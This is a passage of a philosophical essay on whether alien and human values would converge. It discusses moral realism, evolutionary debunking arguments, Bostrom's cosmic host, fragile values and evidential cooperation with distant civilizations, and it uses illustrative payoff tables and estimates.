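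Nobody has ever been in those conditions, and anyone can blame a disagreement on some hidden distortion. With aliens, we would also have to decide what counts as a distortion. Wilson's imaginary termite scholar would consider the love of darkness a moral insight and the human objection to cannibalism a prejudice.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer offer a way to tell the two apart in *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014). They would distrust a moral belief if natural selection can explain why people hold it whether or not it is true. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their children, but not why they accept Henry Sidgwick's principle that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. An animal that acted on this principle would leave fewer descendants, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer conclude that people accept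 it through reason. Reason evolved because it was useful, but it also lets people do advanced physics that was no use to their ancestors.

Very different species might come to agree if each discounted its inherited biases. Humans would discount their bias towards family, worker termites their devotion to the colony, and clones their indifference to other clones. This might leave them all with impartial concern, but it might also leave them with nothing if all their values come from selection or culture. Nate Soares's account of human kindness shows how wide concern could arise without any insight, as a rough feeling that selection never had time to narrow.

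Sentient species might also share some evidence about value, a possibility that the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse discuss in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). On one view, goodness is a property of experiences, and having a good experience inclines a person to believe that it is good. Pain seems to work similarly, since it is hard to imagine being in agony without thinking it is bad. Any species that felt pain would then have some of the same evidence. MacAskill and Moorhouse see some merit in this view but are not confident in it, and it would not show why a stranger's pain should matter.

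In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics* (2016), Michael Huemer points out that over the last few centuries many societies have turned against slavery, torture, conquest and the subordination of women. He argues that human genes have changed too little in that time to explain the trend, and that unrelated cultural changes should not all move in the same direction. He concludes that people have been gradually discovering moral truths.

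MacAskill and Moorhouse give three other explanations for this kind of trend. It might be an accident of which countries came to dominate, since modern values could have been less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if the Soviet Union had won the Cold War. Liberal societies might do better economically. Or trade and the fear of war might reward conformity. For example, the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people with modern values are bound to see history as leading towards themselves, just as everyone along a beach at sunset sees a line of glints on the water pointing straight at them. They borrow this image from the writer Douglas Hofstadter.

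The economic explanation would give some reason to expect the same trend among industrial aliens, but perhaps only until machines replaced their workers. The other two explanations would give much less. Even if Huemer is right, many of the groups that gained from the trend could protest, strike and argue for themselves, which chickens cannot do. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that digital minds might be designed never to complain. The historical record is therefore weakest as evidence about how settlers would treat the creatures least able to defend themselves.

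### Ethics and mathematics

Moral realists often compare ethics to mathematics. Aliens would presumably agree that there are infinitely many prime numbers, even though their brains evolved separately from ours. If moral truths are equally independent of biology, a sufficiently intelligent species should discover them too.

In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science*, Wilson and the philosopher Michael Ruse criticize philosophers for treating ethical premises like mathematical propositions, as if they were eternal truths that had nothing to do with human evolution. Ruse argues in *Evolution and Morality* (1984) that Pythagoras's theorem has to hold once there are right-angled triangles, but he thinks there could be rational beings who regarded pure hatred as their highest duty.

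Mathematicians mostly agree about what follows from given axioms. Pythagoras's theorem follows from the axioms of flat geometry and fails on a curved surface. Moral disputes are often about the axioms, such as whether a stranger's suffering gives anyone a reason to act. Aliens could agree completely with humans about what impartial concern implies without sharing that concern.

Errors in mathematics also tend to come to light, because a civilization that got its arithmetic wrong would lose its probes. A civilization could be wrong about the moral standing of animals and still reach every galaxy within range. Moral truths may exist, but a species would be less likely to notice that it had missed them.

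### Ruse's aliens

Ruse discusses extraterrestrial evolution, science and morality in *Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?* (1985). He thinks human morality is an adaptation for cooperation and could easily have been different. Termites lose the parasites they need for digestion when they moult, and get them back by eating each other's faeces. Ruse suggests in *Evolutionary Ethics* (1986) that if humans had evolved similarly, some of their highest moral duties would have been very strange.

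Immanuel Kant held that morality binds all rational beings, and a Kantian can reply that the termites' duty only looks different. Both species might accept a duty to stay alive, which for termites requires an unusual diet. If a strange duty is only a shared principle applied to special circumstances, it should lapse when those circumstances change. Termites with medicines to replace the parasites, for example, should give up the practice. Yudkowsky's fictional aliens kept eating their children after they could limit births, and if real aliens did something similar, the Kantian reply would fail in their case.

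Ruse then imagines a society whose members hate one another and believe that they ought to. He compares them to the Cold War superpowers, since they could still cooperate warily, each knowing that the others were hostile. They might grant each other liberty, but only out of self-interest. A Kantian could answer that the haters have adopted roughly the right rules. However, the rules would protect only those whose anger the haters had reason to fear.

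Ruse's main argument against moral realism is that an objective morality would be redundant. He asks us to imagine two worlds that are identical except that only one contains moral truths. Natural selection would give the inhabitants of both worlds the same moral beliefs, since selection depends on who leaves descendants, not on which beliefs are true. People might even believe that they should love their neighbours when in truth they should hate them.

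Realists have a good reply to Ruse's comparison of a world with moral truths and a world without them. If basic moral truths are necessary, as mathematical truths are, then no possible world lacks them, and the comparison makes no more sense than comparing a world where 7 is prime with one where it isn't. But this reply defends only the existence of moral truths and doesn't explain how natural selection could have put any species in a position to know them.

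The historian of science Robert Richards accepts that evolution gave humans their moral capacity, but in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019) he argues that a radically different alien moral system is impossible. One could defend this claim by defining morality partly by its content, so that a code of hatred would not count as a morality. Aliens could still live by such a code and settle galaxies.

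### Street's dilemma

Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) focuses on how people could know moral truths. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, and Street asks realists how that influence is related to the moral truth. If there is no relation, selection could have pushed people towards the truth only by a remarkable coincidence. She compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.

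A realist could say instead that ancestors who perceived moral truths left more descendants. Street replies that biologists have a simpler explanation. Ancestors who valued their children's survival raised more children, whether or not survival has any value independent of what people think. She concludes that realism is probably false and that value depends on the attitudes of creatures that value things.

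Reflection would lead both aliens and humans to the moral truth only if natural selection had happened to leave both species close enough to it. If each species had a one-in-ten chance of this, and the two evolved independently, both would be close enough only one time in a hundred.

David Enoch replies in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection favours beliefs that help creatures survive, so it tends to produce beliefs roughly in line with what is good, without anyone having to perceive moral truths. Critics object that he assumes a moral truth to explain how people know moral truths. But realists can answer that people also have to rely on their senses to explain why their senses are reliable.

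Even if Enoch's reply works, it supports only a loose agreement between species. It suggests that aliens would value staying alive and keeping their group together, but those values are compatible with worker policing in honeybees and with the morality of Yudkowsky's child-eaters. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply to Street would support closer agreement if it succeeded, because impartiality is the principle they think selection cannot explain.

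### Moral Twin Earth

Two species might also reflect without error and still reach different answers. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons developed this problem in the early 1990s with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth. They were arguing against the theory that a moral word refers to whatever natural property regulates people's use of it, much as "water" refers to H₂O.

Suppose that on Earth, the property of having the best consequences regulates the word "right". On Moral Twin Earth, where people are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy, the property is conformity to certain duties. According to the theory, a human who calls an act right and a Twin Earther who calls it wrong can both be correct, because their words refer to different things. Horgan and Timmons think this result is wrong, since the two plainly disagree about what to do.

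Some realists reply that "right" refers to the same property on both planets because both peoples use the word to settle how to act. One of the two peoples is then mistaken. This view restores a single moral truth for everyone, but realists must still explain how the mistaken people could ever discover their error. Other realists accept that each people has its own moral truth and say that the conflict between them is only practical. If they are right, moral truths exist and both species can discover them, but reflection would not bring their values together. The existence condition in the table must therefore require one moral truth for both species.

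### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. An agent could be better than any human at prediction and planning and still want only to make paperclips.

Bostrom's thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Realists can accept it and still expect most evolved species to care about morality, because social animals that judge one another benefit from having a conscience. Realists can also say that a fully rational agent would respond to moral reasons. Bostrom allows for this, since by "intelligence" he means roughly skill at choosing means to ends. A brilliant alien that ignored moral reasons would then be irrational in the realist's sense, but it could still spread through space just as fast.

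MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that the moral truth would motivate people even if everyone could find it. Moral realists disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that an act is wrong and feel no reluctance to do it. If people can, a society might learn the moral truth and carry on as before. Otherwise, learning the truth could make people reluctant to continue a way of life they like, so they may avoid learning it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that charity may provide examples of both, since some people come to believe that they ought to give and still don't, while others resist lectures about giving.

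They add that the moral truth would probably seem very strange. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner might suspect that, after countless years of reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over anyone else, but they would probably still buy the present. A wiser adviser might not help, because an argument that takes a million years to appreciate may have no effect on someone who hears it today. They compare this to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest.

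Some people hope that wealth will solve this problem. Self-interested wants are easier to satisfy than altruistic ones, so even a weak wish to do good might eventually control most of a very rich society's spending. The evidence so far is not encouraging. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. Because billionaires reinvest most of their income, their giving is a larger share of what they spend, perhaps 20–50%. But some selfish wants are hard to satisfy too, since someone who collects galaxies might always want another.

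All of this evidence comes from humans. Members of a eusocial species might be more willing than humans to sacrifice themselves for a principle, and members of a solitary species less willing. Aliens whose ancestors could agree only through open-ended inquiry might care more than humans do about finding out what is right. Nobody knows how common such species are, so a probability of 0.5 for motivation mostly reflects ignorance.

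### Whether there is time to reflect

Motivation also has to come before a species' values are locked in. A species might need a million years to reach the moral truth, but an early government, a successful religion or a fleet of probes with fixed instructions could lock in its values within centuries. MacAskill and Moorhouse call such obstacles "blockers". Blockers also include catchy ideas that whoever considers them is very likely to adopt, and competition that determines the future without anyone choosing it.

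The pressure to hurry comes mainly from rival factions within a civilization, so civilizations that have already ended internal competition have the best chance of reflecting for long enough. But ending that competition can require the kind of control that locks in values, and whoever holds that control may not want an open inquiry.

### Agreement without a moral truth

If anti-realists are right, reflection can still remove factual errors and contradictions. A species that eats its young because it wrongly believes that they feel nothing might stop when it learns otherwise. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think that many questions about values would remain open. They give the example of two people who both become utilitarians and want as much happiness as possible. The two could still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences have the most of it and what kinds of brain or computer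 produce those experiences most efficiently. If no fact makes one answer correct, they have no reason to settle on the same one.

The method of reflection is also a matter of choice. People differ in how much they trust their intuitions, how much they value simple theories and how far they are willing to move from their initial views. Aliens could differ from humans in all these ways. If there were one correct method that everyone ought to use, that would itself be a moral truth of the kind anti-realists deny.

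In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) suggests that agreement could come from dealings between civilizations instead. He uses "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilizations, superintelligent machines, beings running a simulation that contains us, or gods. He thinks a host probably exists, and that it may support norms that people have reason to respect.

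These norms could arise in several ways. Civilizations with advanced AI advisers and the power to redesign themselves might develop similar values. Bostrom thinks the fact that human societies haven't yet done so is only weak evidence against this, because their circumstances are about to change profoundly. Civilizations that meet could bargain, and even enemies might want a common rule, as two countries at war might both wish for an arbitrator strong enough to stop them. Civilizations that never meet could still cooperate by predicting one another's choices and adjusting their own, provided they reason in similar ways.

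Bostrom's proposal depends on five assumptions. The members of the host must be rational in a sense that makes them predictable to one another, and they must be able to coordinate. They must have lasting preferences about places they don't control. Some of those preferences must give outsiders a reason to comply, and a superintelligent AI must be able to find out what they are. If each assumption had a probability of 0.7 given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be about 17%.

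Coordination may be the hardest to achieve. A message between galaxies can take millions of years, and a civilization cannot easily check what happens deep inside a neighbour's territory. A far stronger civilization can impose a rule without the other's agreement, but that is domination. Predicting one another's choices requires similar ways of reasoning, so it works worst between the species whose values differ most. An AI also could not discover by thought alone which aliens exist or what they have agreed.

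The civilizations that try to influence distant places may also be a minority, and their norms would then not represent quieter civilizations. Bostrom leaves open whether the host would allocate votes by person, by civilization, by joule of free energy or in some other way. If votes depended on energy, a planet of animals would have almost no say.

Bostrom's argument that a host exists relies heavily on an infinite universe, many universes or a simulation, and he says that advanced aliens are arguably not likely to exist within the observable universe. But uA depends on aliens close enough to settle the galaxies that humanity's descendants could otherwise reach, and a host could exist without having any members that close.

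Bostrom gives moral realists another reason for humility. If moral truths don't depend on anyone's agreement, older and more knowledgeable civilizations may understand them better than humans do, and humans have no particular reason to trust their own species, given its troubled history. That would allow uA to be higher than uH. But if intelligence and goals can vary independently, a civilization might know far more about ethics than humans do and still not act on that knowledge. Bostrom notes that a superintelligence would follow cosmic norms out of prudence if doing so served its interests, but would need moral motives to follow them for moral reasons.

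### How likely convergence is

MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the right moral view and act on it, even under reasonably good conditions. They give no probability for this, but in the same essay MacAskill estimates that, if humanity survives, the expected value of its future is 5–10% of the best it could achieve.

One argument that reflection could drive values apart is that people have barely begun to reflect. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction are still close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. In a simple model of this, each person's views wander at random, and the typical distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time.

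The same model can include an alien. Suppose two humans start with the same values, an alien starts a distance D away, and reflection leaves the humans a typical distance L apart. Each human then ends up about √(D² + L²) from the alien. If L equals D, the alien is 41% further from each human than the humans are from each other, but if L is three times D, it is only 5% further. Long, unguided reflection would therefore make the two humans almost as foreign to each other as either is to the alien.

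MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion by considering three possibilities: almost no beings with different preferences would converge, humans would converge with one another but not with aliens or AIs, or a reasonably large fraction of all three groups would converge. They consider the second the least plausible of the three, although many people find it natural. If the best futures are a tiny fraction of the possible ones, shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to them. Only something outside human nature, such as very strong arguments for the correct view, could do that, and it would lead aliens there too.

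The extent of convergence affects the value of human expansion. At a replacement share of 0.84, human expansion would be worth about 0.92R if only humans converged and aliens created a tenth as much value, compared with 0.16R under broad convergence. With no convergence, most of the possible value would probably be lost by any one person's values, whether humans or aliens expanded. Human ancestry therefore matters most if only humans converge, which MacAskill and Moorhouse consider the least plausible possibility.

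Their argument depends on the target being tiny. Someone who mainly wants to prevent torture, or would be content with a galaxy of reasonably happy people, has a much larger target, and shared human sympathies might be enough to reach it. People may also refuse to let reflection change their values much. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves suspect that many would find their fully reflective selves undesirably strange and ignore those selves' advice. In that case, humanity's descendants might stay close to ordinary human values, aliens might stay close to theirs, and the initial differences would last.

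They recommend acting mainly as if broad convergence were possible, because people can achieve more if it is. Without convergence, someone who began with a billionth of all power and multiplied it by a hundred would raise the value of the future, by their own standards, by only about one part in a million. This is a reason to prepare for convergence, but it isn't evidence that convergence will happen.

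MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about partial agreement combined with trade, in which as few as one person in a million might act on the correct view. For example, a majority with ordinary tastes could keep the Milky Way and leave all the other reachable galaxies to a minority who wanted to fill them with happy lives. An alien minority might make the same deal with its own majority. There would be much less to trade if the majority also wanted as many galaxies as possible. Being able to bargain also means being able to make threats, and if bad outcomes count for a hundred times as much as good ones, spending 1% of all resources on carrying out the worst threats would make the whole future worse than nothing.

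## How an anti-realist should value a universe shaped by aliens

An anti-realist has to rank alien and human futures by somebody's attitudes. Most would use their own reflective values, since few people want to judge these futures by opinions they would drop after learning more. This choice seems to favour humanity's descendants even before we know anything about aliens.

### The similarity argument

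Finnveden briefly argues in *Quantifying Anthropic Effects on the Fermi Paradox* that a human anti-realist should expect other humans to be more likely than aliens to share their values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the reasoning in more detail in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*. What a person would value on reflection probably depends on human culture and the structure of the human brain, and humanity's descendants would inherit more of both than aliens would. Whoever settles the galaxies will have powerful tools for getting what they want. An anti-realist should therefore expect to prefer what humanity's descendants would do with a galaxy to what aliens would do.

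The argument does not assume that aliens are cruel. Brauner and Grosse-Holz call two sets of preferences parallel if they agree exactly, anti-parallel if one sees value exactly where the other sees disvalue, and orthogonal if each values what the other is neutral about. They think strangers' preferences are much more likely to be orthogonal to ours than anti-parallel, because there are many possible preferences and few are exact opposites. As a rough illustration, if values were directions in a 100-dimensional space, the cosine of the angle between two of them would be 1 for parallel values, 0 for orthogonal ones and −1 for anti-parallel ones. For two random directions, the cosine is typically only about 0.1 away from zero.

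The argument shows which future to prefer but not by how much. *Longtermist Implications of Aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* lists three conditions needed for the difference to be large: a person cares only about their own precise values, aliens' values vary much more than human ones, and the person is confident that humanity's descendants will act on the person's values. These conditions are hard to meet together, because the more precise someone's values are, the less likely any civilization, human or alien, is to act on them.

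Similarity also affects optimists and pessimists differently. In an example from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, Ana expects human expansion to do more harm than good. If aliens would do even worse, the prospect of their arrival gives her a reason to think better of human survival. Chris expects human expansion to be good. He should value it more if aliens would be harmful and less if they would merely be less good. If both futures are bad, human expansion improves matters once the alien future is more than 1/s times as bad as the human one, where s is the replacement share. That is 1.19 times at a share of 0.84 and 1.56 times at 0.64. (Finnveden gives the threshold as 1.4.)

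However, Ana should not assume that aliens would be worse, because settlers with orthogonal values might also create fewer minds that suffer.

### Four anti-realists and three futures

Anti-realists differ in what they value, so they can rank the same futures differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that the human-descended future contains 50 units of happiness and 50 units of specifically human goods, such as friendship, humour and music as people know them. The alien future contains 40 units of happiness and 2 of human goods. Both contain 10 units of suffering and 80 units of fulfilled aims among their inhabitants. The empty future contains none of these.

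| What the person values | Empty | Alien | Human-descended | Value added by human expansion (s = 0.84) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific human goods | 0 | 2 | 50 | 48.3 |
| Happiness minus suffering, wherever it occurs | 0 | 30 | 40 | 14.8 |
| Happiness minus ten times the suffering | 0 | −60 | −50 | 0.4 |
| Fulfilment of others' aims | 0 | 80 | 80 | 12.8 |

Each row has its own scale, so numbers can be compared only within a row. The last column is the value of the human future minus 84% of the value of the alien one.

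Aliens would hardly replace humanity's descendants for someone who wants specific human goods. To them, human expansion keeps 97% of the value it would have if nobody else could settle the galaxies. They have the strongest reason to accept the similarity argument, but they would also lose most of what they want if humanity's descendants stopped caring about friendship or music.

Someone who values happiness wherever it occurs has much less at stake, because human expansion keeps only 37% of its value. Human ancestry matters to this person only as evidence of how much happiness settlers will create. If a species that felt little grief or boredom turned out to be happier than humans, this person should prefer that species.

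The person who mainly wants to prevent suffering prefers the empty universe. Tomasik, counting only suffering, estimated a probability of about 70% that human space colonization would cause more suffering than it reduces. But if aliens are coming anyway, nobody can choose to keep the universe empty, and human expansion is almost exactly neutral in the table. A small change in the assumptions, from 10 units of suffering in the human-descended future to 12, would lower the value of human expansion to −19.6.

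Someone who values the fulfilment of others' aims has no preference between the two settled futures, but has to decide whose aims count. Machines that felt nothing but aimed to turn galaxies into monuments could fulfil that aim almost perfectly. If their aims count, a galaxy of monuments could be as good as a galaxy of happy lives. Most people attracted to this view would probably count only the aims of sentient beings, which would bring it much closer to the concern for happiness.

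If an anti-realist values diversity, the worth of one civilization depends on what else exists. Suppose each distinct civilization contributes value equal to the square root of its resources. Aliens with all 100 units of resources would contribute 10. If aliens and humanity's descendants had 50 units each, they would contribute 7.1 each, or 14.1 together. Human expansion would then add 4.1, even if aliens were just as good as humans and would otherwise have used everything. The formula for the value of human expansion leaves out this gain because it assumes that value is proportional to resources.

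### Complex and fragile values

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that people who would be happy with a very strange future want more specific things than they realise. He thinks human values are complex. *Complexity of Value* explains that a machine's preferences would need to contain a large amount of information for it to do the right thing without learning anything more from humans. Yudkowsky also thinks human values are fragile, meaning that losing just one part can destroy nearly all the value of a future.

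Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except a dislike of repetition might replay one highly optimised experience forever. Another mind might want the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends but not care whether it actually did either. He also imagines an unconscious mind that makes real discoveries that nobody enjoys, though he isn't sure this is possible.

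Whether such losses would destroy nearly all of a future's value depends on how its parts combine. Suppose ten aspects of a future each get a score between 0 and 1, and one scores 0 while the rest score 1. The future's value is 0.9 if we average the scores, but 0 if we multiply them. With multiplication, even a future that scores 0.9 on all ten aspects has a value of only 0.35. Yudkowsky's position is between the two, since he thinks that losing any one of several aspects would destroy nearly all the value, but that this isn't true of every aspect.

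Yudkowsky usually illustrates this with a machine that fills the universe with paperclips. Evolved aliens would probably keep more of what humans value, but they could easily lack a part of it, such as the craving for novelty. Every animal has to balance exploring against repeating what has worked best so far. Yudkowsky argues that the human craving for novelty is only one way of doing this, and that many minds would explore just enough and then repeat the best thing they had found. For example, an alien civilization might find its favourite song and play nothing else for a billion years.

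Many people would find that future dull, but someone who wanted only happiness might consider it close to ideal. So for an anti-realist, fragility is a property of particular people's values, and Yudkowsky's examples will persuade only those who share his reaction to them. Simple values are not automatically safer, though. Someone who wanted only paperclips would get almost nothing from humanity's descendants. Simple values are satisfied when other civilizations happen to want the same thing or produce it by accident. *On the Fragility of Values* gives the example of carbon dioxide, which the modern world produces in large amounts although nobody is trying to maximise it.

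Another suggestion from the same discussion is that an agent pursuing other goals would still make a good world if it also gave human values some weight and could satisfy them with few resources. How much humans would get depends on whether the agent's goals have diminishing returns. Suppose aliens give their own goals 99 times as much weight as ours. If each additional star adds the same value for both sets of goals, they will use every star for their own. If the value of each set of goals grows with the square root of the number of stars used for it, they will use about 0.01% of the stars for ours, or ten million in a galaxy of 100 billion.

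A person with modest wants has less to fear from aliens. Suppose someone would be fully satisfied by one galaxy of flourishing lives anywhere, and 100 alien civilizations each have an independent 5% chance of creating one. The chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%, so human expansion adds almost nothing. If the person insists that the lives be human, humanity has to survive and hold one galaxy, but the person loses nothing if aliens take the rest.

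### Cosmopolitan values as human values

Nate Soares hopes that humanity will befriend artificial minds, meet aliens who change its idea of what is good, and have descendants whose goals would baffle their ancestors. He thinks this hope gives people a reason to care a great deal about whose values shape the universe, so wanting the future to follow human values may be less provincial than it sounds.

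He argues that cosmopolitan values, which give weight to the good of other minds, however strange, are themselves human values. Aliens may have them too, but nothing guarantees it. A cosmopolitan should be happier to hear that friendly, sentient aliens are about to turn a galaxy into a great civilization than that a machine is about to turn it into paperclips. Being cosmopolitan does not mean averaging everyone's preferences or treating all outcomes as equally good.

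Soares imagines ant-like aliens who are about to wipe out a weaker species, the Fuzzies, in their own territory. A cosmopolitan cares about both the ants and the Fuzzies, whether or not either cares about anyone else. A cosmopolitan who cared less about the Fuzzies as a compromise with the ants would be less cosmopolitan.

Soares also rejects the idea that some neutral standard could replace human values. If the sand on a distant planet spelled out a set of goals, people would have no reason to adopt them unless something they already cared about gave them one. Even people who call present human values flawed are relying on a standard in human minds. *Value is Fragile* adds that people who imagine attractive alien worlds have usually filled them with sentient beings, enjoyable experiences and variety, and so have applied human preferences without noticing.

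This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it does not show that humanity's descendants would be more cosmopolitan than aliens. People also inherited xenophobia, though Soares expects them to reject it on reflection. He notes that human concern has widened over time, but factory farming is a reason for doubt. If a cosmopolitan learned that some alien species had wider sympathies than humanity's descendants, they should prefer that the aliens settle the universe, at least where the two compete for the same galaxies.

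Soares would welcome aliens even though humanity would get a smaller part of the universe. But if humanity's descendants had three times as much territory as a neighbour, he doubts that they should give away a third of it to equalize the shares, because he expects them to create more cosmopolitan value with it. Under the square-root model, he is right only if humans use resources better. If humans and aliens use resources equally well, equal shares are better than a three-to-one split, by 14.1 to 13.7. If human territory counts double, the three-to-one split is better, by 22.3 to 21.2.

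### Testing for species bias

A preference for humanity's descendants is biased towards one species if it is based on ancestry itself. For example, humanity's descendants might build an empire that depends on suffering workers, while aliens elsewhere build a society of kind, curious and happy people. Someone who judged the two futures by what they contain would choose the aliens, so anyone who still preferred the empire would be choosing it because its rulers were descended from humans.

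All four anti-realists can pass this test. Even the one who wants specific human goods should value an alien friendship or joke as much as a human one if it is the same kind of thing, because having narrow tastes is different from being loyal to a species. An anti-realist can also be loyal to humanity without making a factual mistake. But they can't then claim to be judging impartially, and they might find on reflection that they care less about ancestry than they thought.

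A fair standard can still produce a biased estimate. People know human music and kindness well but can only guess what aliens are like, so they may compare the best future they hope for from humanity with the worst they can imagine from aliens. They can partly correct for this by basing their predictions about humanity's descendants on how humans have behaved, including how they have treated chickens, rather than on human ideals.

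Aliens who also use the similarity argument would conclude that their own descendants should settle the galaxies. If anti-realism is true, humans and aliens can both be right by their own standards, just as two parents can each reasonably hope that their own child will win a race. But if each civilization pursues only its own values, both may end up with less of what they want.

### Cooperation without contact

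Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, argues that civilizations can avoid this loss even if they never meet. Researchers now call this idea evidential cooperation in large worlds. *Cooperating with Aliens and AGIs* explains that such cooperation involves no physical or causal interaction, and that it matters because most of the universe is probably beyond what we can observe.

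Suppose some humans care only about preventing suffering and live where little suffering is left. They could reduce it slightly, which is worth 1 to them, or use the same resources to create a society full of art and science. Distant aliens who love art would value that society at 100. The aliens face the opposite choice, because their world is full of art but also has suffering they could relieve using few resources. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with the humans' payoff first in each cell.

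| | Aliens serve their own aims | Aliens serve the humans' aims |
|---|---|---|
| Humans serve their own aims | 1, 1 | 101, 0 |
| Humans serve the aliens' aims | 0, 101 | 100, 100 |

Whatever the aliens do, the humans gain 1 by serving their own aims, so under causal decision theory they should do that. But if the aliens reason in the same way, both sides end up with 1 instead of 100. Under evidential decision theory, the humans should also consider what their choice indicates about aliens who think as they do. Serving the aliens' aims is worthwhile if it raises the probability that the aliens serve human aims by more than one percentage point.

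The idea goes back to a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. In Oesterheld's version, 20 people who think alike each choose, without communicating, whether to add $2 to each other person's payoff or $5 to their own. If everyone gives, each gets $38, and if everyone takes, each gets $5. Someone who takes while the others give gets $43. Giving has the higher expected payoff if it makes each of the other 19 at least 13.2 percentage points more likely to give, because 19 × $2 × 0.132 is just over $5.

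Distant aliens would resemble us much less than Hofstadter's players resemble one another, but there may be very many of them. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents elsewhere have no correlation with us. If the remaining agents number a billion, and our cooperation makes each 1% more likely to cooperate, we should expect ten million more cooperators.

A player also cannot exploit the correlation by adopting a rule such as "everyone cooperates except Dennis". The other players have no reason to favour Dennis. If his reasoning leads him to make an exception for himself, that is evidence that the others have each made one for themselves.

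### How much weight to give alien values

Evidential cooperation would bring the four anti-realists closer together. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* explains that people should then work on whatever they are comparatively best at among all the priorities of the cooperating value systems, not simply on their own top priority. Someone who wants happiness and someone who wants to prevent suffering would each avoid actions that slightly help their own cause but badly damage the other's.

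In *Implications of ECL* (2023), Finnveden tries to estimate how far this should go. The estimate is for people with "universe-wide" values, who would care mostly about distant places if they could affect them enough. Finnveden suggests that such people should give other humans' universe-wide values at least 10% as much weight as their own, and would be surprised if random aliens' values deserved more than half as much. Suppose an alien future is worth 0 by a person's own values and 1 by the aliens'. Giving the aliens' values a weight of one half raises uA from 0 to 0.5. At a replacement share of 0.84, this reduces the value of human expansion from R to 0.58R.

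Finnveden considers this a minor reason to worry less about extinction, partly because humanity could settle some space that aliens would never reach. The larger effect may be on how AI built by humans treats other civilizations. Finnveden thinks evidential cooperation could make it about 1.5 to 10 times as valuable to ensure that a misaligned AI treats aliens better.

### Doubts about evidential cooperation

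The main doubt about evidential cooperation concerns decision theory. Someone who accepts causal decision theory will regard a correlation between our choices and those of unreachable aliens as irrelevant. Riché's estimate of the replacement share also depends on evidential reasoning, but only about exact copies of humanity. Evidential cooperation works only if our choices are also evidence about agents who think like us but want different things, because exact copies share our values and have nothing to gain from such a trade.

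Oesterheld thinks our decisions are correlated with those of aliens who have different values, since agents can use the same decision theory to pursue almost any goal. Finnveden is less sure. A person's decision may mostly be evidence about what very similar people will decide, and shared values may be an important part of that similarity. Aliens' minds and circumstances could be different enough to make the correlation negligible. We also know little about what aliens want. Finnveden's safest guesses are that they would want more space and prefer neighbours who cooperate.

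Another objection is that evidential reasoning confuses signs with causes. Suppose a gene makes people want to chew gum and also causes fatal throat abscesses, while gum gives some protection. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Most people who chew gum carry the gene, so they die more often than other people. Someone who reasoned carelessly from this correlation would give up gum and lose its protection. Oesterheld replies that agents who reason alike are correlated because they use the same reasoning, not because of anything like a gene. Philosophers have proposed decision theories that recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with similar agents.

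Our cooperation might also be evidence that some aliens will do the opposite. Oesterheld considers this unlikely to matter much, because learning that one agent cooperates would normally make us expect more cooperation from others. The members of a large group also cannot all be opposites of one another, because if A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same thing.

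In an infinite universe, it is also unclear what it means to increase the number of cooperators if there are already infinitely many. CLR's *Overview* of the subject lists work from 2017 to 2025 but notes that the topic is not currently one of the center's research priorities. The practical case for giving aliens' values much weight on these grounds is therefore weak, even for people who find the basic argument convincing.

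### Acting without knowing whether realism is true

Someone unsure about realism might average over both views. Suppose they think each is equally likely. If realism is true, they have no reason to expect either species to do better, so uH and uA are both 1, and human expansion is worth 0.16R at a replacement share of 0.84. If anti-realism is true, they expect that, judged by their own standards, aliens will create a fifth as much value as humanity's descendants, and human expansion is worth 0.83R. The average is about 0.5R. On these assumptions, even a modest credence in anti-realism is a reason to favour humanity's descendants.

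But realism might favour aliens if, as Bostrom suggests, older civilizations understand moral truths better than humans do. If uA were 1.3 under realism, human expansion would be worth −0.09R on that view, and the average would fall to 0.37R. This argument assumes that the aliens would act on what they knew. Aeon's *How the Discovery of Extraterrestrial Life Would Change Morality* describes a strong form of realism in which any sufficiently sophisticated moral agent would perceive the same moral facts and be motivated by them, but notes that few philosophers hold it.

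The average also assumes that a unit of value under realism is worth the same as a unit under anti-realism. If value instead mattered ten times as much when it is objective, then with uA at 1.3 under realism, the combined result would be slightly negative. Philosophers have no agreed way to set this ratio. Some people think nothing would matter if realism were false, which would let them ignore anti-realism when deciding what to do. Anti-realists disagree, since they care about their children and about suffering without believing that an objective truth requires them to.

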